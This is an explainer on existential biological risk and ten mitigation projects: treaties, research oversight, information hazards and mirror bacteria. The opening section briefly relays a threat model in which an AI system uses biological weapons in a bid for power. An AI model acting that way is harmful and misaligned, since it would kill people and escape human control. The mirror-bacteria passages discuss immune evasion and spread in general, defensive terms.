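# Ten projects for reducing existential biological risk, and which of them individuals can contribute to

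## Existential biological risk and how the ten projects were chosen

Existential biological risk is the risk that a biological event kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. The event could be a natural pandemic, a laboratory accident or the deliberate release of an engineered pathogen. Even the worst epidemics on record fell well short of this. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the population in the regions it struck, and European civilisation faltered but recovered.

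Andrew Snyder-Beattie leads biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk (part I)* (2026), he distinguishes two routes to an existential outcome. The direct route is a pathogen that kills everyone. The indirect route is either a pathogen that kills so many people that the survivors cannot rebuild an industrial civilisation, or an AI system that uses biological weapons as part of a bid for power. Snyder-Beattie now thinks most of the risk comes from the indirect route. The longer he has worked on the subject, the less likely he thinks it is that a pathogen could kill literally everyone, even in exotic cases.

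He also attributes more than 99 per cent of the extinction risk to technology rather than nature. The argument rests on how long humans have already survived. If natural causes had carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction in every century, the odds of *Homo sapiens* surviving its roughly 3,000 centuries would be worse than one in ten trillion. At 0.1 per cent, the odds would be about one in twenty, which is unlikely but possible, so the true risk is probably lower still. Humans have no comparable record with engineered pathogens, because nobody has yet built one that could cause extinction.

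### Two classes of threat

A human-to-human threat is a pathogen that people catch from other people, as they catch influenza or COVID-19. An environment-to-human threat is a pathogen that persists in soil, dust, water or air and infects people from there. An existing and fairly limited example is the fungus that causes valley fever, a lung infection people get by inhaling spores from dry ground. The extreme case is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that immune systems might fail to recognise because their molecules would be mirror images of those in known life.

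People can escape a human-to-human pathogen by staying away from each other, and some households, islands and ships would manage it, but nobody can avoid contaminated outdoor air for long. Snyder-Beattie therefore thinks that outright extinction might require a substantial amount of environment-to-human spread. He wants defences against both kinds of spread because he thinks human-to-human attacks are probably much easier to carry out and could still bring down a civilisation.

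Very deadly diseases can spread widely, although a common objection is that they kill their hosts before the hosts can infect others. A pathogen that persists in the environment doesn't depend on living hosts to carry it, and fungal infections that pervade the environment have driven several frog species extinct. A pathogen can also spread long before it kills. HIV typically causes lethal symptoms eight to ten years after infection, and it circulated for decades before doctors identified it in the 1980s. An airborne virus with the same timing could infect most of the world before anyone knew it was dangerous. Lethality does help defenders in one respect, because people who can see that a disease is killing those around them will accept much stricter precautions than they did for COVID-19.

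### How large the risk is

In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in August 2025, Snyder-Beattie gave his own estimate of a 1 to 3 per cent chance of a biological catastrophe that would threaten human survival within our lifetimes. For comparison, he cited an estimate from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, of roughly even odds of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years.

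The 1 to 3 per cent is his own judgement, not the output of a model. He has spent years on the question, and he also runs a large grant programme premised on the risk being serious. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk (part II)* (2026) he divides the risk among accidents, state weapons programmes and non-state groups, and says that this division relies on "vibes and heuristics". He is also somewhat inconsistent about what the figure measures. In the interview he used threats to survival and extinction interchangeably, but his later writing treats direct extinction as unlikely. The figure makes most sense as the chance of permanent ruin by any route.

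The most systematic attempt to collect such numbers is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events in the near future. The organisers counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports these median forecasts for the period to 2100:

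| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The two groups' estimates roughly agree for catastrophes but differ a hundredfold for extinction by engineered pathogens. The experts' estimates deserve little weight on their own. Fourteen biorisk experts began the exercise but only seven answered the final survey, and the organisers had recruited partly among people who already studied existential risk. The organisers also kept these questions out of the main tournament, because they feared that written arguments about how a pathogen might kill everyone would themselves be dangerous. Participants therefore gave numbers without having to explain or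 defend them.

The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their median forecast was zero biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, both for states and for non-state groups. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates to particular pathways, or may have been thinking of pathways the questions left out, such as release by an AI system. The different end dates, 2050 and 2100, could explain some of the gap.

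The two groups' forecasting records so far don't settle the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared their accuracy after 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. Both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. Anyone who thinks AI will make biological weapons easier to build therefore has some reason to regard the 2022 figures as out of date.

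Older estimates differ just as widely. Williams lists several, including 2.05 per cent for extinction by 2100, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom reported in 2008. The highest is from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, who in *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the next century.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has argued at length that such numbers are too high. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, finds no argument in Ord's chapter on pandemics that supports the figure of 1 in 30. He objects mainly that Ord has not met the burden of proof. He argues that most conceivable events have a vanishingly small chance of ending humanity, so anyone who proposes a figure as high as 3 per cent needs to give a detailed account of how it would happen. He says Ord lists facts that everybody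 accepts (laboratories leak, biotechnology is getting cheaper, the Soviet Union had a large weapons programme) and then gives a number that does not follow from them.

Thorstad also thinks Ord tells those facts selectively. Ord reports the size of the Soviet programme, its stockpiles and its accidents, but leaves out a bioweapons expert's assessment, which Thorstad quotes, that in twenty years the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. A state that wants a deterrent already has a more controllable option in nuclear weapons. A thousand-page study of risky pathogen research that the US government commissioned modelled a worst case of 80 million deaths, which is horrifying but far short of extinction.

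This is a strong criticism of Ord's text but a weaker case that the risk is tiny. One reader replied that biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than biology in 2023, and that no empirical evidence about 2085 could exist yet. Thorstad appeals to a sceptical consensus among experts, but the papers he cites for it in this instalment concern do-it-yourself biology and terrorism, a narrower subject than engineered pandemics over a whole century. The scientists' public warnings about mirror bacteria, which came after he wrote, describe the kind of concrete mechanism he said people had failed to give him. In *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, 80,000 Hours fairly describes every strand of the evidence for extreme biological risk as "equivocal".

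Published estimates therefore run from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30, and nobody has a method for choosing between them. That uncertainty matters less in practice than it first appears to. The superforecasters, the less worried group, gave a 0.8 per cent chance of losing at least a tenth of eight billion people, which comes to more than six million expected deaths. Their 0.01 per cent chance of extinction adds fewer than one million among people now alive. By their estimates, catastrophes short of extinction are most of the reason to act, at least for someone who counts only the living, and most of the same defences work against both.

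### Prevention, detection and response

Health-security planners commonly sort defences into prevention, detection and response, and the ten projects follow that order. Prevention means stopping anyone from making or releasing a dangerous pathogen. Snyder-Beattie calls it Plan A, and his team spent most of its 2025 budget on it. He attributes the largest share of the risk to non-state groups. Their main obstacle has been a lack of skill and materials, so he favours measures that keep both out of reach, such as screening DNA orders and putting safeguards on AI models. He attributes about 5 per cent of the risk to accidents by well-intentioned people.

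*Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* (2026), an announcement of a training programme, gives the standard reason for not relying on prevention alone: it has to work every time, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. Detection shortens the time between a release and when people start to protect themselves. It matters most against a pathogen that spreads unnoticed.

Snyder-Beattie considers it hopeless to prepare a vaccine or drug for each likely pathogen as a defence against a deliberate attacker, who can pick one that is not on the list. Few lists drawn up ten years ago would have included mirror bacteria. He starts instead from the fact that any pathogen has to enter people's bodies to harm them, and can do so only by a handful of routes. People can sterilise water, food and surfaces, and they can cover their skin, but they cannot stop breathing, so most of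 the effort goes into protecting the air they breathe. Defences that block these routes are pathogen-agnostic, meaning they work against any pathogen, including one that nobody anticipated.

Protection factors and log reductions measure how well masks, protected rooms and germicidal lamps work. The protection factor is the concentration of particles outside a mask or room divided by the concentration inside. If a litre of outdoor air holds 5,000 particles and a litre inside the mask holds 50, the protection factor is 100, and the mask keeps out 99 per cent of particles. Each log reduction is a tenfold cut, so a lamp that leaves 1,000 of 1,000,000 microbes alive has achieved three logs. A protection factor of 100 is equivalent to two logs, and one of 1,000 to three.

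Protection factors multiply when barriers are used in series. If an infected person wears a mask that removes 99 per cent of the particles they breathe out, and the person next to them wears one that removes 99 per cent of what they breathe in, the masks together cut the dose by a factor of up to 10,000, or four logs. An environmental source such as soil can't be masked, so all the protection against an environment-to-human threat has to come from barriers around the people exposed. Plans for that case therefore include clean rooms as well as better masks.

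### The published lists

In January 2022, Snyder-Beattie and Alley's *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)* proposed six areas of work: an early detection centre, much better protective equipment, medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests), a stronger Biological Weapons Convention, sterilisation technology, and refuges where a rotating group of people would always be in quarantine. They thought most of these could cut catastrophic biological risk by more than 1 per cent of its current level (0.01 percentage points if the risk were 1 per cent). They said they had not investigated the details thoroughly, and they did not recommend medical countermeasures as a general focus, partly because some of that research could also help an attacker.

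Snyder-Beattie published "The Four Pillars" in October 2025 and explained the plan at length in his interview with 80,000 Hours. The pillars are protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection, and medical countermeasures developed quickly once the threat is known. The first three are meant to buy time for the fourth. He estimated that a concerted effort could put those three in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. He reached this view after coming to think that existing respirators and good air filtration might be enough for a household to survive something like mirror bacteria. He had previously assumed it would take spacesuits and airlocks.

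The third list is "10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk", by Chris Bakerlee, a member of Snyder-Beattie's team. The EA Forum's weekly digest (2026) recommended it in mid-May 2026. Bakerlee gives each project a "victory condition" with a date and looks for people willing to take charge of one. He chose projects he thought lacked an owner and left out several that other groups were already working on, so an area's absence from the list doesn't mean he thinks it unimportant.

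There is no standard list of projects, and Bakerlee says his is neither exhaustive nor ranked. The three lists are not independent, since Snyder-Beattie co-wrote one, wrote another and leads the team that produced the third. Other groups choose different projects. Rethink Priorities' *Concrete projects for reducing existential risk* offers twenty ideas across all existential risks and describes its research as very preliminary. Even Coefficient Giving's *Request for proposals: biosecurity* includes ultraviolet disinfection and rapid diagnostics, neither of which has an entry among Bakerlee's ten.

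The ten projects combine the three lists. Nine of Bakerlee's ten entries each fall within a single project, and the other, on testing safeguards with simulated attacks, covers both DNA screening and AI.

| Project | Stage | Entries on the 2026 list | Earlier lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Biosecurity norms | Prevention | None | 2022: Biological Weapons Convention |
| 2. Mirror bacteria | Prevention | Mirror-life policy | None |
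| 3. DNA synthesis screening | Prevention | Simulated attacks on safeguards | None |
| 4. AI safeguards | Prevention | Simulated attacks on safeguards; demonstrations for policymakers | None |
| 5. Metagenomic surveillance | Detection | None | 2022: early detection centre; third pillar |
| 6. Reusable respirators | Response | Equipment stockpiles; home-made respirators | 2022: better protective equipment; first pillar |
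| 7. Far-UVC and clean indoor air | Response | None | 2022: sterilisation; second pillar |
| 8. Home clean rooms and food reserves | Response | Home-made clean rooms; particle monitors; food stockpiles | Second pillar (clean rooms) |
| 9. Faster vaccines and drugs | Response | None | 2022: medical countermeasures; fourth pillar |
| 10. Awareness and recruiting | All stages | Raising awareness; finding project leaders | None |

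Refuges are the only area on the 2022 list without a project here. Snyder-Beattie and Alley guessed that each refuge would cost $100 million to $300 million, and the later lists focus on protecting people in their existing homes and workplaces.

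## Project 1: Biosecurity norms

Norms are rules that people follow because the law requires it or because their funders or colleagues expect it. Most people with the skill to build a dangerous pathogen work for a government, a university or a company and have a career to lose, so norms have some influence on them. Norms have much less influence on terrorist groups. This may partly explain why the treaty banning biological weapons appears on the 2022 list of projects but on neither of the later ones, since Snyder-Beattie attributes the largest share of the risk to non-state groups.

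### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons, and 189 states had joined by September 2025. According to a 2025 background document from its secretariat in Geneva, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, to destroy any they have, and not to help anyone else get them. They also have to stop people on their territory from doing these things.

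The ban covers germs and toxins of any type or quantity that has no peaceful justification, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Defining the ban by purpose extends it to engineered organisms that did not exist in 1972, but it also makes cheating hard to prove. Vaccine plants and weapons plants use much the same equipment, and a laboratory can destroy its cultures before an inspector arrives.

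The treaty has no inspectors. Its members spent much of the 1990s negotiating a legally binding protocol to add verification. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories. The talks ran by consensus, so one refusal ended them. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings, points out in *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) that the other members could have carried on if the rules had not required consensus, as several delegates wanted at the time. But a protocol without the United States, which has the largest biotechnology industry, would have verified much less.

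Two weaker tools remain. Members are supposed to submit a yearly report on their laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. As of September 2025, the most reports filed in any year was 113, so about two members in five filed nothing even in the best year. A member that suspects another of cheating can also complain to the UN Security Council. Russia was the first to do so, in October 2022, over US-supported biological laboratories in Ukraine. The Council considered Russia's draft resolution but did not adopt it, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The complaint procedure is weak because each of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself.

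The secretariat of the Biological Weapons Convention has four official posts, up from three before the 2022 review conference. An introductory booklet, *Biological Weapons Convention*, puts the treaty's annual budget at just over $2.1 million as of September 2024. The organisation that enforces the equivalent treaty on chemical weapons has several hundred staff, its own inspectors and a budget of roughly $80 million. Even the smaller sum has been hard to collect. Arms Control Law's *CWC 20th anniversary* (2017) describes how unpaid dues nearly closed the secretariat that year. An urgent letter from the American, British and Russian ambassadors helped bring in enough money to extend the staff's contracts to December. A reserve fund created in 2018 eased the problem but did not solve it.

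The most serious attempt to repair the convention since 2001 began in December 2022, when the review conference set up a working group on seven topics, including verification, and urged it to finish before the end of 2025. By the end of the group's December 2025 session, delegates had agreed only about half of the draft report. By late August 2026 they had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

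The draft would create a body to advise members on new science and technology, a mechanism for helping poorer countries with peaceful biology, and a group to discuss verification. After 55 days of negotiation over four years, members had nearly agreed to continue discussing verification, but they still disagreed about whether those talks could lead to anything legally binding. Export controls were at least as hard to settle. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them equipment, while exporting countries want to keep making the final decision.

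CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that states have no obligation to stand by the agreed parts of the report unless members accept all of it, and names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The group's final session opened on 7 December 2026 with the report still unadopted, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged delegates to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. If they do, the report goes to a review conference in 2027.

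### Oversight of research that could make pathogens more dangerous

Some scientists alter pathogens to learn which changes would make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. They hope to tell disease monitors what to look for and help vaccine developers start earlier. Critics of this work, often called gain-of-function research, think the benefits are speculative and that an accident or a theft could start the kind of pandemic the work is meant to prevent. The dispute intensified in 2011, when teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin reported bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012.

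The United States has rewritten its rules several times since. It paused funding for some of this research in 2014 and replaced the pause in 2017 with a review process, which examined only a handful of projects. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to replace it. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran and paused it at home until the new policy was ready. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

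The 120 days ended in September 2025 without a replacement. In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, and microbiologists complained that the order's definition was too vague to apply consistently. American rules of this kind have also long been conditions of federal funding, so they don't bind a company or a privately funded laboratory. The order called for a plan to cover such work, but binding rules would probably need an act of Congress.

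Canada regulates work with pathogens directly rather than through research funding. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, in full force since December 2015, anyone who works with a human pathogen above the lowest risk group needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada, whether they work at a university, at a company or at home. The agency can inspect their facilities, people who handle the most sensitive agents need a security clearance, and research institutions must file a plan for identifying work that someone could misuse. Breaking the act is a crime. Licensing gives the government a list of who is doing the work, which American officials don't have, but it doesn't determine which experiments are worth the risk.

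### Information hazards and the unilateralist's curse

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The dispute over the bird flu papers was about one. Publishing a description of a gap in a safeguard, or an essay comparing ways to attack, would also create one. Nobody can take such information back once it is out, so the least worried person who has it effectively decides whether it gets published.

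The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. If five people each hold the same dangerous finding, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to release, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). With twenty people, it is 88 per cent.

The five could agree to act only together, but that has a price. Suppose the finding is actually useful, and each person has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. The two kinds of mistake trade off as follows:

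| Rule for the five people | Chance that a dangerous finding gets out | Chance that a useful finding stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| Two must agree | 8% | 0.05% |
| Three must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Asking even one other person removes most of the danger and takes almost no effort. But if everybody has a veto, one mistaken person can block work that should go ahead. The figures are based on the assumption that people make mistakes independently. People who trained together and read the same papers will often make the same mistakes, so it helps to ask someone from outside the group.

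The 2026 list of projects raises the opposite worry, that biosecurity has moved too close to the bottom row. The list's author used to urge great caution and still discourages people from brainstorming ways to kill everyone, but he now thinks that he and others gave too little weight to the downsides of caution. He argues that secrecy does more harm than it used to, because the field is working against a deadline set by advances in AI, and that sharing does less, because freely downloadable AI models may end up leading attackers to the worst information anyway.

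Secrecy can discourage people from joining the field. One commenter on Snyder-Beattie and Alley's 2022 list knew people who had stayed out because nobody would tell them what there was to work on. Another had recently heard of experts who worried that respected researchers might join and be careless with information. With about 160 full-time people, by Bakerlee's estimate, the field is too small to turn many away. Bakerlee's point about AI models is persuasive for facts already scattered through the literature, but much weaker for a new result, which no model has learned yet. Publishing more about defences and general risks, while staying careful with new methods, addresses most of both worries.

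### How well norms have held

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositary governments in 1972, but it broke the treaty on a huge scale. Around the time the treaty came into force, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, as cover for a weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years. Defectors revealed much of the truth, beginning with the microbiologist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

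The treaty did not restrain the Soviet leadership, and the programme was exposed by people who had worked inside it. That is an argument for one of Snyder-Beattie and Alley's ideas, prizes for whistleblowers. They also suggested paying a team to search public sources such as publications, job advertisements and equipment purchases for signs of a hidden programme. Like the prizes, this would not need the agreement of 189 governments.

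He Jiankui's case shows a norm failing among scientists. In November 2018 He, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. Chinese guidelines had forbidden implanting such embryos since 2003, and the organisers of an international summit had called the step irresponsible in 2015. Several scientists abroad knew of his plans or of the pregnancy, but none raised a public alarm. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later added the offence to its criminal law. Nearly all colleagues agreed that the experiment was wrong, but they had no obvious place to report it and no duty to do so.

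In 1974, a group of leading molecular biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, publicly asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they understood the dangers. As far as anyone knows, laboratories followed this voluntary norm. The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with graded safety precautions, which the US government turned into funding rules the next year. Compliance was easier because only a small number of laboratories could do the work, the request was temporary, and it came from the people with the most to gain by carrying on. The effort to ban mirror bacteria (Project 2) shares some of those advantages.

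Guthrie argues that the weapons treaty deserves more credit than it gets, because biological weapons have not spread as many people feared fifty years ago. They have not spread, but it is hard to know how much of that is due to the treaty, since many armed forces had already concluded that germs were slow and unpredictable weapons. The treaty probably matters most at the margin, by making programmes shameful and therefore secret, which leaves them smaller and harder to staff. Still, the Soviet programme shows that a determined state can do a lot in secret.

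### What a non-specialist can do

Governments sometimes ask for public comment before they change rules on laboratories or risky research, and few ordinary people reply. In the United States, these requests appear in the Federal Register. A useful comment is short and answers the question asked, for example by recommending that the rules cover privately funded laboratories, as Canada's do. US agencies have to respond to significant comments on formal regulations, but usually not to comments on guidance and funding policies, so those carry less weight.

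A letter to a legislator works best with a specific request and a date. In almost any member country, a constituent can ask whether the government has paid its treaty dues, whether it filed this year's report, and whether it will support talks on verification at the 2027 review conference. Members are due to set the dates of that conference at their annual meeting on 14 to 16 December 2026. Expectations should be modest, because the 2025 annual meeting could not agree on its own rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), and ended on the first of its three scheduled days. A constituent's letter will not change Iran's or Russia's position, but it can help with dues and yearly reports, since each government can fix those alone and officials may simply have neglected them.

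Individuals can more easily get involved in community laboratories, where members of the public do biology as a hobby, and in student competitions. The largest competition, iGEM, has student teams engineer microbes and other organisms, and has its own biosecurity staff. Someone without a biology degree can join a community laboratory and help to write its code of conduct, or ask a local iGEM team how it handles safety. He Jiankui's case suggests that these groups should name a person to whom anyone can report a worry, and promise that the report will not count against whoever makes it. The direct effect on existential risk is small, because hobbyists rarely handle anything dangerous. The larger benefit is in shaping the habits of students, some of whom will run laboratories in twenty years.

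Diplomats can disagree over codes of conduct too. In August 2026 the working group argued over one sentence about the Tianjin guidelines, a model code for scientists that Chinese and American institutions helped draft. The United States wanted to delete the sentence, Iran wanted to "take note" of the guidelines, and China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Laboratories can adopt the code without waiting for countries to agree.

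Finally, individuals can help by withholding dangerous information. Before publishing anything that could help an attacker, a writer should show it privately to two people who know the field and have no stake in the piece, and publish only if both agree. If the writer and both reviewers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of missing a real danger, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If each is equally likely to see danger in a harmless piece, the rule will hold that piece back 27 per cent of the time, so it makes sense only for new methods, ideas for attacks and flaws in safeguards. Someone who finds such a flaw should tell the organisation responsible before telling anyone else. Articles about masks, air filters or treaties don't need the check.

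## Project 2: Preventing the creation of mirror bacteria

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, a cell built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, and nobody is known to be trying. This project aims to turn scientists' widely shared view that mirror bacteria should not be created into binding rules for laboratories before the technology exists.

### Handedness

Many molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, a property chemists call chirality. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order and differ only in how they interact with other handed molecules, much as left and right hands differ in which glove they fit. One form of carvone, for instance, smells of spearmint and the other of caraway, because the receptors in the nose are also handed.

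Life uses only one of the two mirror-image forms of most of its building blocks. As WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains, amino acids, the units of proteins, are almost exclusively left-handed, and sugars, including those in DNA, are right-handed. Evolution can't reverse this, because it works in small steps and a cell would have to flip all its molecules at once. A mirror organism could therefore only come from a laboratory.

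Chemists already make individual mirror molecules. The enzymes that break down ordinary proteins don't work on mirror ones, so a mirror-image drug can last longer in the body. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and the risks of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high, because only something that replicates can spread.

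### The argument against building them

As early as 1992, a letter in *Science* warned that mirror life "would have built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life" (cited in Smith, 2025, *Opening remarks*). But nobody assessed the risk thoroughly, and governments funded work towards mirror cells. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation made two grants totalling nearly $4 million to design and build them (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

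In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published the assessment in a short *Science* article, with a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them had spent years working towards mirror life. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that most of the group were initially sceptical that mirror bacteria could pose major risks.

The immune system identifies bacteria largely by whether their molecules fit its own. Some immune cells also cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces, which prompts the body to make antibodies. Both processes depend on the handedness of the molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Adamala and colleagues therefore expect many human and animal defences to work badly against a whole mirror bacterium. They suspect the same of plants and invertebrates,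 whose immune systems are less well studied.

Weak defences matter because bacteria constantly enter the body through tiny breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. Normally the immune system clears them before they multiply. Most disease-causing bacteria have adaptations for surviving the immune response, often specific to a few host species. A mirror bacterium might not need such adaptations, so it could infect an unusually wide range of animals and plants. Its unchecked growth inside the body would probably be harmful and could be fatal.

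In nature, viruses and amoebae limit the growth of ordinary bacteria. Marine biologists estimate that viruses alone kill about a fifth of the ocean's microbes every day. Viruses that attack natural bacteria could not infect mirror ones, many other predators might be unable to eat them, and most of the antibiotics that competing microbes produce might not work. Mirror bacteria could then behave like an invasive species with few natural enemies. Infected animals would carry them to new places, and contaminated soil and water would repeatedly expose people, livestock and crops. That would make them an environment-to-human threat, which home clean rooms (Project 8) are meant to protect against.

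Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections from mirror bacteria in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They do not estimate how likely this is.

They also reject building a safe version. Scientists could make a strain depend on nutrients found only in laboratories, but it might evolve out of that dependence, people make mistakes, and someone could remove the safeguard on purpose. WHO expects that only a few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria and that no vaccine would be ready. Even if companies developed new drugs for people, nobody could treat all the other affected species.

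### What is disputed

The experiments on immunity used isolated mirror molecules. A whole bacterium would present the body with thousands of different molecules, including some that have no handedness, and immune cells might respond to enough of them to provide some protection. Mucus and coughing would also remove mirror bacteria as effectively as they remove other bacteria. Researchers can't test a real mirror bacterium without creating the danger, but they can reduce the uncertainty by exposing immune cells to more kinds of mirror molecules, as Adamala and colleagues recommend.

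Sceptics also doubt that mirror bacteria could find enough food outdoors. Most sugars and amino acids in nature have the wrong handedness for them, so the bacteria might grow slowly and compete poorly with ordinary bacteria. Adamala and colleagues reply that some nutrients have no handedness, and that many natural environments and animals' bodies contain enough of them for common bacteria to grow.

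A made-up example shows why the answer matters. Suppose a mirror bacterium could divide only once in ten days, far more slowly than its rivals. If starvation and other hazards killed 5 per cent of the population each day, it would still double about every five weeks and grow a thousandfold in a year. If they killed 8 per cent, it would die out. Escaping predators could make up for poor feeding only if other hazards killed few enough of the bacteria, and nobody knows whether they would. Members of Snyder-Beattie's team at Coefficient Giving, who take the threat very seriously, think mirror bacteria would have to compete for food and would probably be scarce in much of the outdoor air.

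The uncertainty is a stronger reason for caution here than it usually is, because governments can lift a ban if later evidence is reassuring, but nobody could remove an organism that had spread through soil and water. The known benefits are also small. Mirror bacteria might be used to produce mirror-image drugs, but chemists can make those drugs in other ways.

Adamala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the ability to create mirror bacteria was likely at least a decade away, and WHO gave the same estimate in February 2026. Two of the scientists, writing for Think Global Health in 2025, gave a range of 10 to 30 years. Scientists cannot yet make every mirror component, and nobody has built even an ordinary living bacterium from entirely non-living parts. These estimates are informed guesses, and faster research, including research done with AI, would shorten them. A long wait makes action less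 urgent, but a rule made now would stop hardly anyone's current work.

The hardest argument is over how much of the preparatory research to restrict. Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting research on mirror molecules, since a mirror organism remained a distant prospect. Adamala and colleagues want no new limits on mirror-image drugs either. The disagreement concerns the steps in between:

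| Work | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Mirror-image drugs and research molecules | No new restrictions (Adamala and colleagues) |
| Buying the units of mirror DNA and RNA | Consider monitoring purchases (Adamala and colleagues) |
| A mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the cell's protein-making machine | A red line for some scientists, according to WHO |
| A complete mirror genome, or enough mirror proteins for a cell | Prevent (Adamala and colleagues) |
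| A mirror bacterium, even with built-in safeguards | Do not permit (Adamala and colleagues) |

The mirror ribosome is the difficult case because it could make mirror proteins for medicine but could also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Banning it would leave a wider margin of safety than banning only complete mirror genomes and protein sets, but would hinder drug research more. If the decade estimate is about right, regulators could reasonably restrict the items in the last two rows of the table now, which would have little effect on drug research, and keep the ribosome under review, provided they revisit it.

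### Where policy stands in December 2026

Scientists have a strong norm against building mirror bacteria. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. The two scientists in Think Global Health knew of no research group that still aimed to create it. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" it would be a very bad idea, though he is one of the 38 and so not a neutral source. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, writes that preventing it is nonetheless proving harder than people might expect.

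Much of the discussion since then has involved a small non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects predictions on policy questions, credits it with coordinating conferences in 2025 and 2026 at institutions including the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore. The fund also helped pay for an American meeting in 2025 that drew more than 125 people, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). Participants mainly discussed how oversight and public debate should develop alongside the science, rather than whether anyone should ever do the work.

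The Fund also asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, to hold a workshop in September 2025. The Academies published the proceedings in 2026, which record the discussion but do not make recommendations.

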